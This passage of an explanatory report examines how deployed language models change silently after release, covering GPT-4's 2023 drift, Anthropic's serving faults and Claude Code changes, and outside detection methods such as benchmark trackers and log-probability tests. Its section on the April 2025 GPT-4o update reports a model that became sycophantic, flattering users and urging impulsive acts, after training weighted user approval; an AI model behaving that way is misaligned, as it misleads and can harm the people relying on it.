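GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. On the prime numbers it rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Much of the change was in how GPT-4 responded to instructions. For the prime number questions, Chen and colleagues instructed the model to think step by step. In March it did, in answers that averaged 638 characters, but in June it mostly answered only yes or no, averaging 4 characters. The steps had helped the March version, which scored only 59.6% without the instruction. On the coding problems, the June version put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version. With only 50 problems, that difference falls just short of the usual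 threshold for ruling out chance. Format also explains at least some of the large gain on the Wikipedia questions, where the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software could not read.

An average score can hide changes in individual answers. On the medical questions, the score fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of the answers differed between the two versions. If every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about 8.2% of all answers got worse and 4.0% got better. A hospital that relied on the answers that got worse would have seen a larger drop than 4.2 points.

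Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study had found a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat. Providers regularly fine-tune the model afterwards, and this affects which abilities it displays. Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the prime-number test. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed prime and the June version almost always guessed composite. Neither version was testing the numbers. The March version listed the possible divisors and then concluded that none worked, without dividing by any of them.

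Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their own test, and the March version still scored higher, by 84% to 51%. This is a weak answer to the criticism because the two sets of composites were very different. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a prime factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or about 84% overall. GPT-4 may not have worked this way, but its March score is no evidence that it could do more.

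The study also compared two versions that OpenAI offered openly under separate dates, so the change it measured was not silent. It better shows what happens to a customer whose alias moves from one version to the next, or whose old version the provider withdraws. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can do damage. Customers work hard to find prompts that work, and software built on those prompts can break when the model's behavior changes. By the definition used here, the marks around the code were a degradation for a company that ran the code automatically, and perhaps an improvement for someone reading it on a screen. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, doubted that GPT-4 had declined but thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here".

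### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

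OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, all under the same name and each involving new training. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the software adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The sycophantic update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

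The total reward for an answer is roughly a weighted sum of the signals:

$$r = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Suppose that a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 1.5 points on user approval. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.5 points, and training discourages it. If both weights are 0.5, flattery raises the score by 0.25 points, and training encourages it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own, but they show how a signal that is useful by itself can lead training to encourage flattery.

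Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the launch process had no test for sycophancy to check their impression. OpenAI released the update based on the evaluation results and the user trial.

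The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The offline tests of the GPT-4o update missed its sycophancy because they did not cover it, though they may have measured mathematics and coding well. In the trial with users, sycophancy counted in the update's favour, because people often approve of answers that agree with them. LMArena's ratings have the same weakness. A developer that had rerun the standard benchmarks on the updated model would probably have found little wrong with it.

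### Three serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's customers got worse answers from Claude because of faults in the software and servers that ran it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* identifies three faults that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September, with the rollout continuing past 16 September |
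| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September at the latest |
| Most probable token sometimes lost | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 4 September |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread load across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

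A fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users, because people send many messages. If 1% of messages are misrouted at random, a user who sends 36 of them has a 30% chance of being affected at least once. In this case the errors were clustered. Once a user had reached a wrong server, later messages tended to go there too, so some people had a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. The misrouting rate also depended on where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

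The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious error.

The third arose from a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computed the probabilities of the next token in a 16-bit format. Near 0.4, neighbouring values in that format are about 0.002 apart, so probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005 both become 0.4004. The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code for the chip, ran some steps in a 32-bit format, which keeps the two numbers distinct. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the program dropped the most probable token altogether.

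Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and worked around it. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could make the bug appear or disappear. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

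Anthropic had evaluations in place throughout and tried changes on small groups of users first, but these checks failed for several reasons, by its account. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can answer a test question correctly even after producing a bad token. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the faults. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load change.

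Any drop in the average score would also have been hard to detect. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the average could fall by at most 0.8 points, even if every one was answered wrongly, while a 500-question test has a standard error of about 1.8 points at a score of 80%. In the worst hour, the average would have fallen by only 1.3 points if misrouting spoiled one in ten of the affected answers that would otherwise have been correct. To reveal the problem, evaluations would also have had to pass through the same servers as customers' requests, and Anthropic did not promise to run them continuously on its live systems until after the incident.

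Anthropic declared the incident resolved on 17 September in its log, *Model output quality* (2025), six weeks after the first fault appeared. At that point, the fix for the misrouting had not reached all of Amazon's customers.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the next round of complaints, in March and April 2026, to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The model's weights had not changed, and neither had the API that developers use to send requests directly to the model.

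On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. A message in the program explained the change, so it was not fully silent, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default, and many complained that Claude had become less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

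The second change, on 26 March, affected how Claude Code handled earlier conversation. The program normally sends the model its previous reasoning at each turn, so that the model can see why it made its earlier decisions. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later turn, leaving only the latest block. Claude had less and less record of what it had been trying to do, and became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the program from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some users used up their allowances faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

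On 16 April Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in its final reply. It removed the instruction four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the complaints, for reasons that differed with each change. Its tests of medium effort had shown slightly lower intelligence, which the company judged acceptable. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. It passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. Many staff were using a different build from the public one, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions even when they tested the public build. Weeks of testing the length limit showed no drop on the evaluations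 Anthropic chose to run. The 3% drop appeared only when engineers removed the system prompt's lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests.

The 3% figure deserves some caution because Anthropic does not give the size of the test or say whether it means percentage points. Picking the worst result from many evaluations also tends to exaggerate the damage, just as publishing the best of 27 variants exaggerates a model's quality. The drop appeared on two separate models, which makes pure chance less likely.

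The bug affected sessions that had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic's testers treated as a corner case but its customers did not. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his own computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. A standard coding benchmark starts each task in a fresh session, so it would have missed this bug even if it ran inside Claude Code. A benchmark that sent requests directly to the model would have missed all three changes. One commenter quoted by InfoQ complained that Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing scores obtained with an older one.

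### What user complaints can show

In both Anthropic cases users noticed a real fault before the company's tests did. This doesn't make every complaint reliable, because a confirmed fault gets a detailed public explanation and a false alarm usually gets none. The Chinese technology site 快科技 remarks that complaints of "降智" (a drop in intelligence) follow more or less every major release. If so, their appearance says little about whether a fault exists. By Bayes' rule,

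$$\frac{P(\text{fault} \mid \text{complaints})}{P(\text{no fault} \mid \text{complaints})} = \frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})} \times \frac{P(\text{complaints} \mid \text{fault})}{P(\text{complaints} \mid \text{no fault})}$$

Reports of a specific symptom are much stronger evidence of a faulty release than general complaints are, as some made-up figures illustrate. Suppose that one release in five has a serious fault, and that general complaints follow 90% of faulty releases and 75% of sound ones. The complaints then raise the probability of a fault only from 20% to 23%. But if Thai words turn up in English answers after 10% of faulty releases and 0.1% of sound ones, reports of them raise the probability from 20% to 96%.

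Users can make general complaints about a model even when nothing is wrong with it. One reason is that the excitement of the first weeks fades, and people notice more of the model's limitations as they use it more. Willison and many other sceptics preferred this explanation in 2023.

Users also give a model harder work as they come to trust it, or make its work harder unintentionally. In the forum thread *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, one user suggests that a coding agent writes more and more documentation for a project, and that this documentation fills the space available for the model's input. The same agent works well on a new, smaller project.

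Chance can also make a model seem to get worse. A model that solves 80% of a user's tasks will fail at least three out of five on about 6% of days. If a million people each give it five tasks a day, about 58,000 of them will have such a day, and they will be mostly different people each day. Users who had a lucky first week will usually see a decline afterward even if the model doesn't change.

The GPT-5.5 complaints of May 2026 show how hard it is to tell these effects from a fault. A user in the thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* wrote that the model had been extraordinary in the first days and was now merely very good, which sounds like novelty wearing off. But a later reply said OpenAI had released a fix for the issue, and aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* dates two fixes in OpenAI's Codex to 16 May.

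In *A brief investigation into the GPT-5.5 regression claims*, a programmer who posts as bisonbear1 (2026) compared results on 21 coding tasks with a run from 5 May. The model solved 18 tasks, down from 19. The programmer called this a real regression on those tasks, though not a broad collapse. But a one-task drop is too small to establish even a limited regression. If the model has an 88% chance of solving each task in both runs, it will score lower on the second about 40% of the time. The results also appeared two days after the fixes, so the test may have come too late to catch the fault.

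The evidence for the complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is weaker still. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) reported a few days after the launch that users had gone from praising the model to complaining about it, and that Chinese-speaking users believed OpenAI was routing them to lesser models. The article attributes the problem to a shortage of computing power but gives no measurements. It presents a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex apps, released on 15 September, as OpenAI's attempted fix, but quotes no statement from the company. Some users said the new version helped but did not solve the problem.

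The article also recommends a web page designed to identify a model from the "random" numbers it produces, since each model tends to favor different ones. If the method works, it could detect a swap to another model, but not lower reasoning effort or a serving fault in the right model. The image bug that OpenAI confirmed later that month affected GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so it does not support the complaints about Astra.

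Unconfirmed complaints can still be plausible. In *Model selection not being honored*, users who had chosen the GPT-5.2 Thinking model in ChatGPT say that a faster model seemed to answer some requests, most often translations and grammar corrections. This pattern is specific enough for OpenAI to check in its logs. By contrast, people in *Codex is rapidly degrading* report poor answers along with freezes and suspected outages, a mixture that nobody could trace to one cause.

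After weeks of rising complaints about Codex in autumn 2025, OpenAI moved its staff to the same setup as the public and assigned a team to look for causes full time. The findings partly supported the complaints. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reported no single large problem, but the team found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and removed it. They also found a fault in the software that restricts which tokens the model can choose. The fault, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, could make an answer switch to Korean in mid-sentence.

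The way people used Codex was also part of the cause. When a conversation nearly reaches the model's input limit, Codex has the model summarise it and continues from the summary. Performance fell with each summary, and a growing share of sessions were long enough to need one. Users had also connected more outside tools, which Tibo and the team advised against. More people were also using Codex, which would increase the number of complaints even if the rate stayed the same.

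The investigation still missed a fault caused by a security change released on 1 October 2025. The change altered the environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) for the commands that Codex ran on some users' computers. Fitch, the user who found the fault, explains in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (2026) that it produced no clear error message because the affected programs fell back on other settings. It appeared only in public releases and only on computers with certain setups. According to his timeline, Fitch reported the fault, with its cause and a way to reproduce it, on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the change was released. OpenAI's finding of no large common cause was therefore compatible with a serious problem for a minority of users.

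Fitch's report was useful because other people could check it, and Stella Laurenzo's 2026 audit of Claude Code shared some of that strength. InfoQ reports that Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it immediately. Session records are more reliable than memory because the user's mood doesn't affect them, though a change in the user's tasks still can. Anthropic's later explanation fits the pattern she described but does not confirm all of her claims.

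A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a model has not got worse. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. In an automated process, a worse answer may go unnoticed until it causes trouble several steps later.

### Denials of deliberate degradation

Many users suspect that providers weaken their models on purpose to save money. OpenAI denied this in 2023, and Zaharia said that his study with Chen and Zou did not suggest it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models".

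The 2026 statement is true only in a narrow sense. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort to make Claude Code faster, knowing from its own tests that the answers would be slightly worse. Some customers may have preferred that, but those who wanted the best answers and did not change the setting got a worse product. Anthropic also deleted old reasoning deliberately, although a bug caused the deletion to repeat.

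Motives are harder to establish. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic deleted the reasoning to cut its costs and used speed as an excuse. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that resuming a very long session could use up a large part of a customer's allowance. Both could be right, since the same processing costs Anthropic money and counts against the customer's limit. Anthropic told Fortune that computing power is scarce across the industry. This gives it a reason to economise but doesn't show that it does so by weakening Claude.

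Some versions of the suspicion can be tested. If a provider lowers quality when demand is high, the same questions should get worse answers at busy hours than at quiet ones, and outsiders can monitor for this difference. Finding no difference would not rule out a permanent cut in quality made after launch week. To check for that, the provider could preserve the exact launch configuration, including the system prompt, precision and effort setting, and have an independent evaluator test it and the current one on the same questions.

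The provider's logs would be more direct evidence. An auditor could use them to see which weights, hardware and settings handled each request, and whether changes coincided with shortages of computing power. The Codex team did part of this when it checked whether hourly user retention varied with time of day, server group, hardware or subscription type. It reported some evidence of a problem with older hardware and mentioned no effect of time of day. But OpenAI did not publish the data, and people can stop using a product for many reasons besides bad answers.

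To learn why a company's staff changed a model's settings, an auditor would need the test results and messages the staff had when they made the decision, because the reason would not be in any log of the settings.

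## Detecting a change from outside

Customers and researchers cannot see a provider's logs, but they can send a model the same requests on different dates and compare the replies. This comparison can show that the model has changed, but it takes far more data to show that the model has become worse.

### Why a decline is harder to show than a change

A tester can show that a model has changed by finding any measurable difference in its replies, such as a word whose probability has moved from 40% to 45%. Almost any change to a model's weights produces many such differences, and the tester can use whichever prompts reveal them most easily.

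A tester can detect a decline only by setting tasks that resemble what customers do, marking each attempt right or wrong, and waiting for enough failures to accumulate. Most changes also make some answers better and others worse, and these effects partly cancel out in the overall score, as they probably did for GPT-4's answers to medical questions in 2023.

Take a coding agent that passes 58% of its tasks and a tester who gives it 50 tasks a day. By the standard error formula, each day's score has a standard error of about 7 points, so 51% on Monday and 65% on Tuesday would be nothing unusual. How many runs the tester needs depends on two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of an alarm when there is a real decline of a given size. To detect a fall from a pass rate of $p_1$ to $p_2$,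 the number of independent runs in each period is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. For a fall from 58% to 54%,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2436+0.2484)}{0.04^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

A tester who makes 50 runs a day needs 48 days of runs before a change and another 48 after it to detect a 4-point fall in the score. A provider could release a new model in that time. A 10-point fall takes only about 390 runs in each period, or eight days, but a 2-point fall takes about 9,600, because halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

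### What repeating the same tasks changes

The figure of 2,400 assumes that every run uses a fresh task. A daily tracker normally repeats the same ones, which removes part of the noise. If the model passes task *i* with probability $p_i$, the variance of a single run on a randomly chosen task has two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \overline{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The first part comes from some tasks being harder than others. The second comes from the model sometimes passing and sometimes failing the same task. When both periods use the same tasks in equal numbers, the first part cancels and only the second remains.

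How much this helps depends on how the model's pass rates vary across tasks. If they are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, about two-thirds of the variance remains, and the tester needs about 1,600 runs in each period. If the model passes each task either 95% or 5% of the time, about 500 runs in each period are enough.

However, a result from a fixed set of tasks applies only to those tasks. Suppose a change lowers performance by 4 points on average, but its effect varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 50 tasks, the average effect has a standard error of 15/√50, or 2.1 points, however often the tester repeats them. A measured drop of 4 points would be just under two standard errors. With enough repeats, the tester could be sure that the model had become worse at these 50 tasks, but not that it had become worse at coding in general.

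Failures on the same day may also share a cause, such as an overloaded server. Fifty failures with one cause are much weaker evidence of a lasting decline than fifty independent failures, so a tester should spread the runs over many days and hours.

Cost is the main obstacle to detecting a change from outside. DailyBench, an earlier project, ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because the runs cost $5 a day.

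### MarginLab's tracker and the January 2026 alert

The best-known public attempt to detect a decline is MarginLab's tracker for Claude Code, set up in response to Anthropic's 2025 account of its serving faults. Every day MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which it chose to limit contamination. *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, a page posted by qwesr123, quotes MarginLab as saying that it has no affiliation with the leading developers and always uses the latest release of Claude Code with the best available model.

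MarginLab runs the tasks directly in Claude Code, with no harness of its own, so it measures roughly what a customer gets. A drop could therefore come from the model, the servers or a new release of Claude Code. Separating these causes would require running an old release alongside the current one. The tracker also records running time, cost, and token and tool-call counts, which can provide clues. For example, if the agent starts making many more tool calls to solve the same tasks, something has changed even if the pass rate stays the same.

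In late January 2026 the tracker reported a statistically significant drop of about 4 points over the past month, from a baseline of 58%. Several readers on the forum Hacker News questioned the statistics. One argued that MarginLab seemed to put a margin of error around one pass rate and check whether the other fell outside it. Both pass rates are measurements, so the test should use the error of the difference between them.

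The thresholds that MarginLab later displayed suggest that this objection is sound. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists how large a change must be to count as significant over a day, a week and four weeks of runs. The last column below shows what each threshold would be at a pass rate of 58% if the baseline came from the same number of independent runs as the period under test.

| Runs in the period | MarginLab's threshold | Threshold with an equally large baseline |
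|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.8 points | 19.3 points |
| 350 | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |
| 1,400 | 2.3 points | 3.7 points |

The strength of the evidence behind the January alert depends on how many runs the baseline contained. The chart began on 8 January and the page was last updated on the 29th, so the recent period contained at most about 1,100 runs. If the 58% baseline were exact, a 4-point drop would be 2.7 standard errors, which is strong evidence. If the baseline also came from 1,100 runs, the drop would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. With a baseline of one week's runs, it would be only 1.3.

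These figures assume the runs are independent. Because MarginLab repeats its tasks, the true error for those 50 tasks is probably smaller, and the drop on them may have been real. MarginLab could settle this by publishing each task's daily results and the dates of the baseline.

Frequent checking also causes false alarms. A tracker that tests for a change every day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days if the daily tests are independent. MarginLab also checks weekly and monthly averages. It could require stronger evidence at each check, but it would need even more runs to detect a real decline.

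Thariq, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, responded to the alert in the discussion. He wrote that Anthropic had fixed a fault in the Claude Code harness, introduced on 26 January and rolled back on 28 January. When asked, he said that Anthropic had internal tests for degradation, but that harnesses were hard to evaluate because people use them for such varied work. The team had added tests to catch this fault.

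The fault's dates do not fit the drop well, so this reply does not prove that the tracker was right. The fault can have affected at most three daily runs, or 150 tasks. To lower the average of 1,100 task runs by 4 points, it would have had to cut the pass rate on those days by 29 points, from 58% to 29%. However, one reader cited a pass rate of 50% at the time of the alert. The fault may have contributed to the drop, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. The rest could be due to chance, a high baseline or some other unidentified change.

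Ofir Press, who co-created SWE-bench, advised MarginLab to run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would produce 1,500 to 3,000 runs daily, enough to detect a 4-point drop within days. MarginLab's 50 daily runs would cost $100 to $150 at Anthropic's standard prices, so Press's plan would cost roughly $3,000 to $9,000 a day. MarginLab pays less by using a $200-a-month subscription.

Press also pointed out that overloaded servers could cause some of the variation in the scores. Other readers replied that a tracker should detect worse answers under heavy load. They are right if the customer gets a worse answer without being told, but a tracker should count requests that fail with an error message separately, because the customer can see those failures and try again. One run a day also cannot show whether quality falls at busy hours, which many users suspect.

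### Tracking the probabilities behind one word

A tester who only wants to know whether a model has changed can find out for a few cents a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the probabilities a model computes before it picks each token. Some services return the logarithms of these probabilities on request, for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A probability of 50%, for example, has a log probability of −0.69.

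If these numbers were always the same for the same prompt, the tester could simply check whether they matched. In practice they fluctuate even when the model is unchanged. The servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips. The method therefore compares averages:

1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.
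2. The tester repeats this *N* times in each of two periods. In the main experiments, *N* is 10.
3. Some tokens appear in one reply's list but not in another's. Since a missing token cannot be more probable than the least probable token listed, the tester gives it that token's log probability.
4. For each token *i*, the tester calculates the average log probability in the first period, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and in the second, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
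5. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between these averages over all *m* tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If the averages for three tokens move from −0.5, −1.8 and −3.1 to −0.6, −1.6 and −3.4, the absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and *S* is 0.2.

To check whether 0.2 exceeds the usual fluctuation, the tester runs a permutation test. Software pools the 2*N* replies, splits them at random into two groups of *N*, recalculates *S*, and repeats the split and calculation many times. If the model has not changed, it should not matter which period a reply came from, so the real *S* should be similar to the shuffled values. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as the real one. The tester counts the result as a change if the *p*-value is below a chosen level, such as 5%.

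One token can be enough to detect a change because fine-tuning and rounding usually alter weights throughout the model, which shifts its probabilities even on prompts unrelated to the change's purpose. Each reply also contains up to 20 finely graded numbers, whereas a coding task yields only a pass or a fail.

### Accuracy and cost

To measure how small a change log-probability tracking can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They fine-tuned some on 1 to 512 real conversations, and in others they deleted part of the weights or added random noise. They then compared the method with a small benchmark, the 100 abstract algebra questions from the academic test MMLU, and with Model Equality Testing, which compares the text of longer replies.

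The table gives each method's AUC, a measure of how well it separates changed models from unchanged ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs are for a year of hourly sampling at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

| Method | AUC | Input and output tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
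| Algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

Hourly sampling here means sending each prompt once an hour, so collecting two sets of ten replies takes 20 hours. Running a complete new test every hour would cost about 20 times as much with any of the methods, but log-probability tracking would still cost under $3 a year.

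Log-probability tracking and the algebra questions are too close in overall accuracy to rank, since their 95% intervals overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). The advantages of log-probability tracking are its lower price and its sensitivity to small changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions required the deletion of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing required the deletion of half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. After one training step, LoRA had changed a model's weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had.

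### A survey of 189 services

Because the method is cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could apply it to 189 endpoints (a model as offered by a particular provider) at ten providers. They sent each endpoint an "x" every hour for up to several months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million replies. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

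This rule is much stricter than the permutation test, so ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to cause false alarms. An *S* of 1.0 means the probability of a typical listed token has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The survey would therefore have missed many of the subtle changes that the method can detect in the laboratory.

Even so, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints over a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be especially stable because anyone can download and keep the weights.

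Endpoints serving open-weight models seem to change more often than those serving closed models. They would account for most of the changes even if both kinds changed at the same rate, because most of the endpoints served open-weight models. But OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which mainly offer closed models, account for about a quarter of the observation time and only three of the changes. A company that hosts other developers' models competes largely on price and speed, so it has reason to keep adjusting its software and hardware.

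OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate there would have been about six, so luck is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that the OpenAI models in the survey did not change in large, lasting ways, at least in how they respond to "x". It does not cover ChatGPT, where OpenAI can change the system prompt, the routing and the model without touching these endpoints. OpenAI's GPT-4o did show a change on Azure.

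Nobody has confirmed what the 37 changes were. The researchers asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one change was probably harmless. On a Chutes endpoint, the listed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Two others appear twice in the count because the same change affected a free and a paid version of the same service.

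The survey therefore shows that unexplained changes are common at companies that host open models, but not how many of those changes made a model worse.

### Methods that need only the text

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. For the rest, a tester has to rely on the output text.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) proposed Model Equality Testing for this purpose. The tester collects many replies to a set of prompts from each of two services, or from one service at two dates, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The version in the comparison above uses 25 prompts and replies of 50 tokens. The statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, needs a measure *k* of how similar two replies are, here based on how many positions contain the same token. If *x* and *x′*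 are replies from the first set, and *y* and *y′* are replies from the second, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

The test compares sets of replies and gives a value that is zero when replies from different sets resemble each other as much as replies from the same set do. The value grows as the sets diverge. The test works on any service that returns text, and it examines whole passages, so it can detect changes that appear only after the first word. But a model set to vary its wording gives different replies even when it hasn't changed, and with few samples this variation hides a small change.

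Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this problem by choosing prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. They call these border inputs. If the model gives the tied tokens scores of $z_A$ and $z_B$, and no other token is a serious contender, the chance that it picks A at temperature *T* is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)/T}}$$

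When two tokens, A and B, are tied for the highest score, the model picks each half the time at any temperature. If a small change in the model raises A's score by 0.01, A's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is too small a shift to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a handful of replies is enough to reveal the change. On an ordinary prompt, where one token is clearly ahead, a low temperature hides such a change because the model picks that token both before and after it.

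Limited numerical precision and fluctuations in the servers' arithmetic make exact ties fairly common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. To find them, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples each of these border inputs 50 times as a reference. Each later check collects three replies to each of five border inputs.

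Three replies to one prompt would not be enough to detect a change. An unchanged model that picks each of two words half the time will give the same word three times in a row 25% of the time, which looks just like a broken tie. It will do this on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time.

In tests on altered versions of nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At a similar cost, Model Equality Testing reached only 0.61, even with the temperature set to zero. With more data, it reached 0.88 for $67 a year. Its low score of 0.670 in the earlier comparison may partly reflect the temperature setting of 1 used there.

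The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they tried. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The changelog of the provider Together AI confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different, larger one. The method can therefore catch a real replacement in normal use, but Together AI announced this change, so not all eight were silent.

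### Checking that the model is the one advertised

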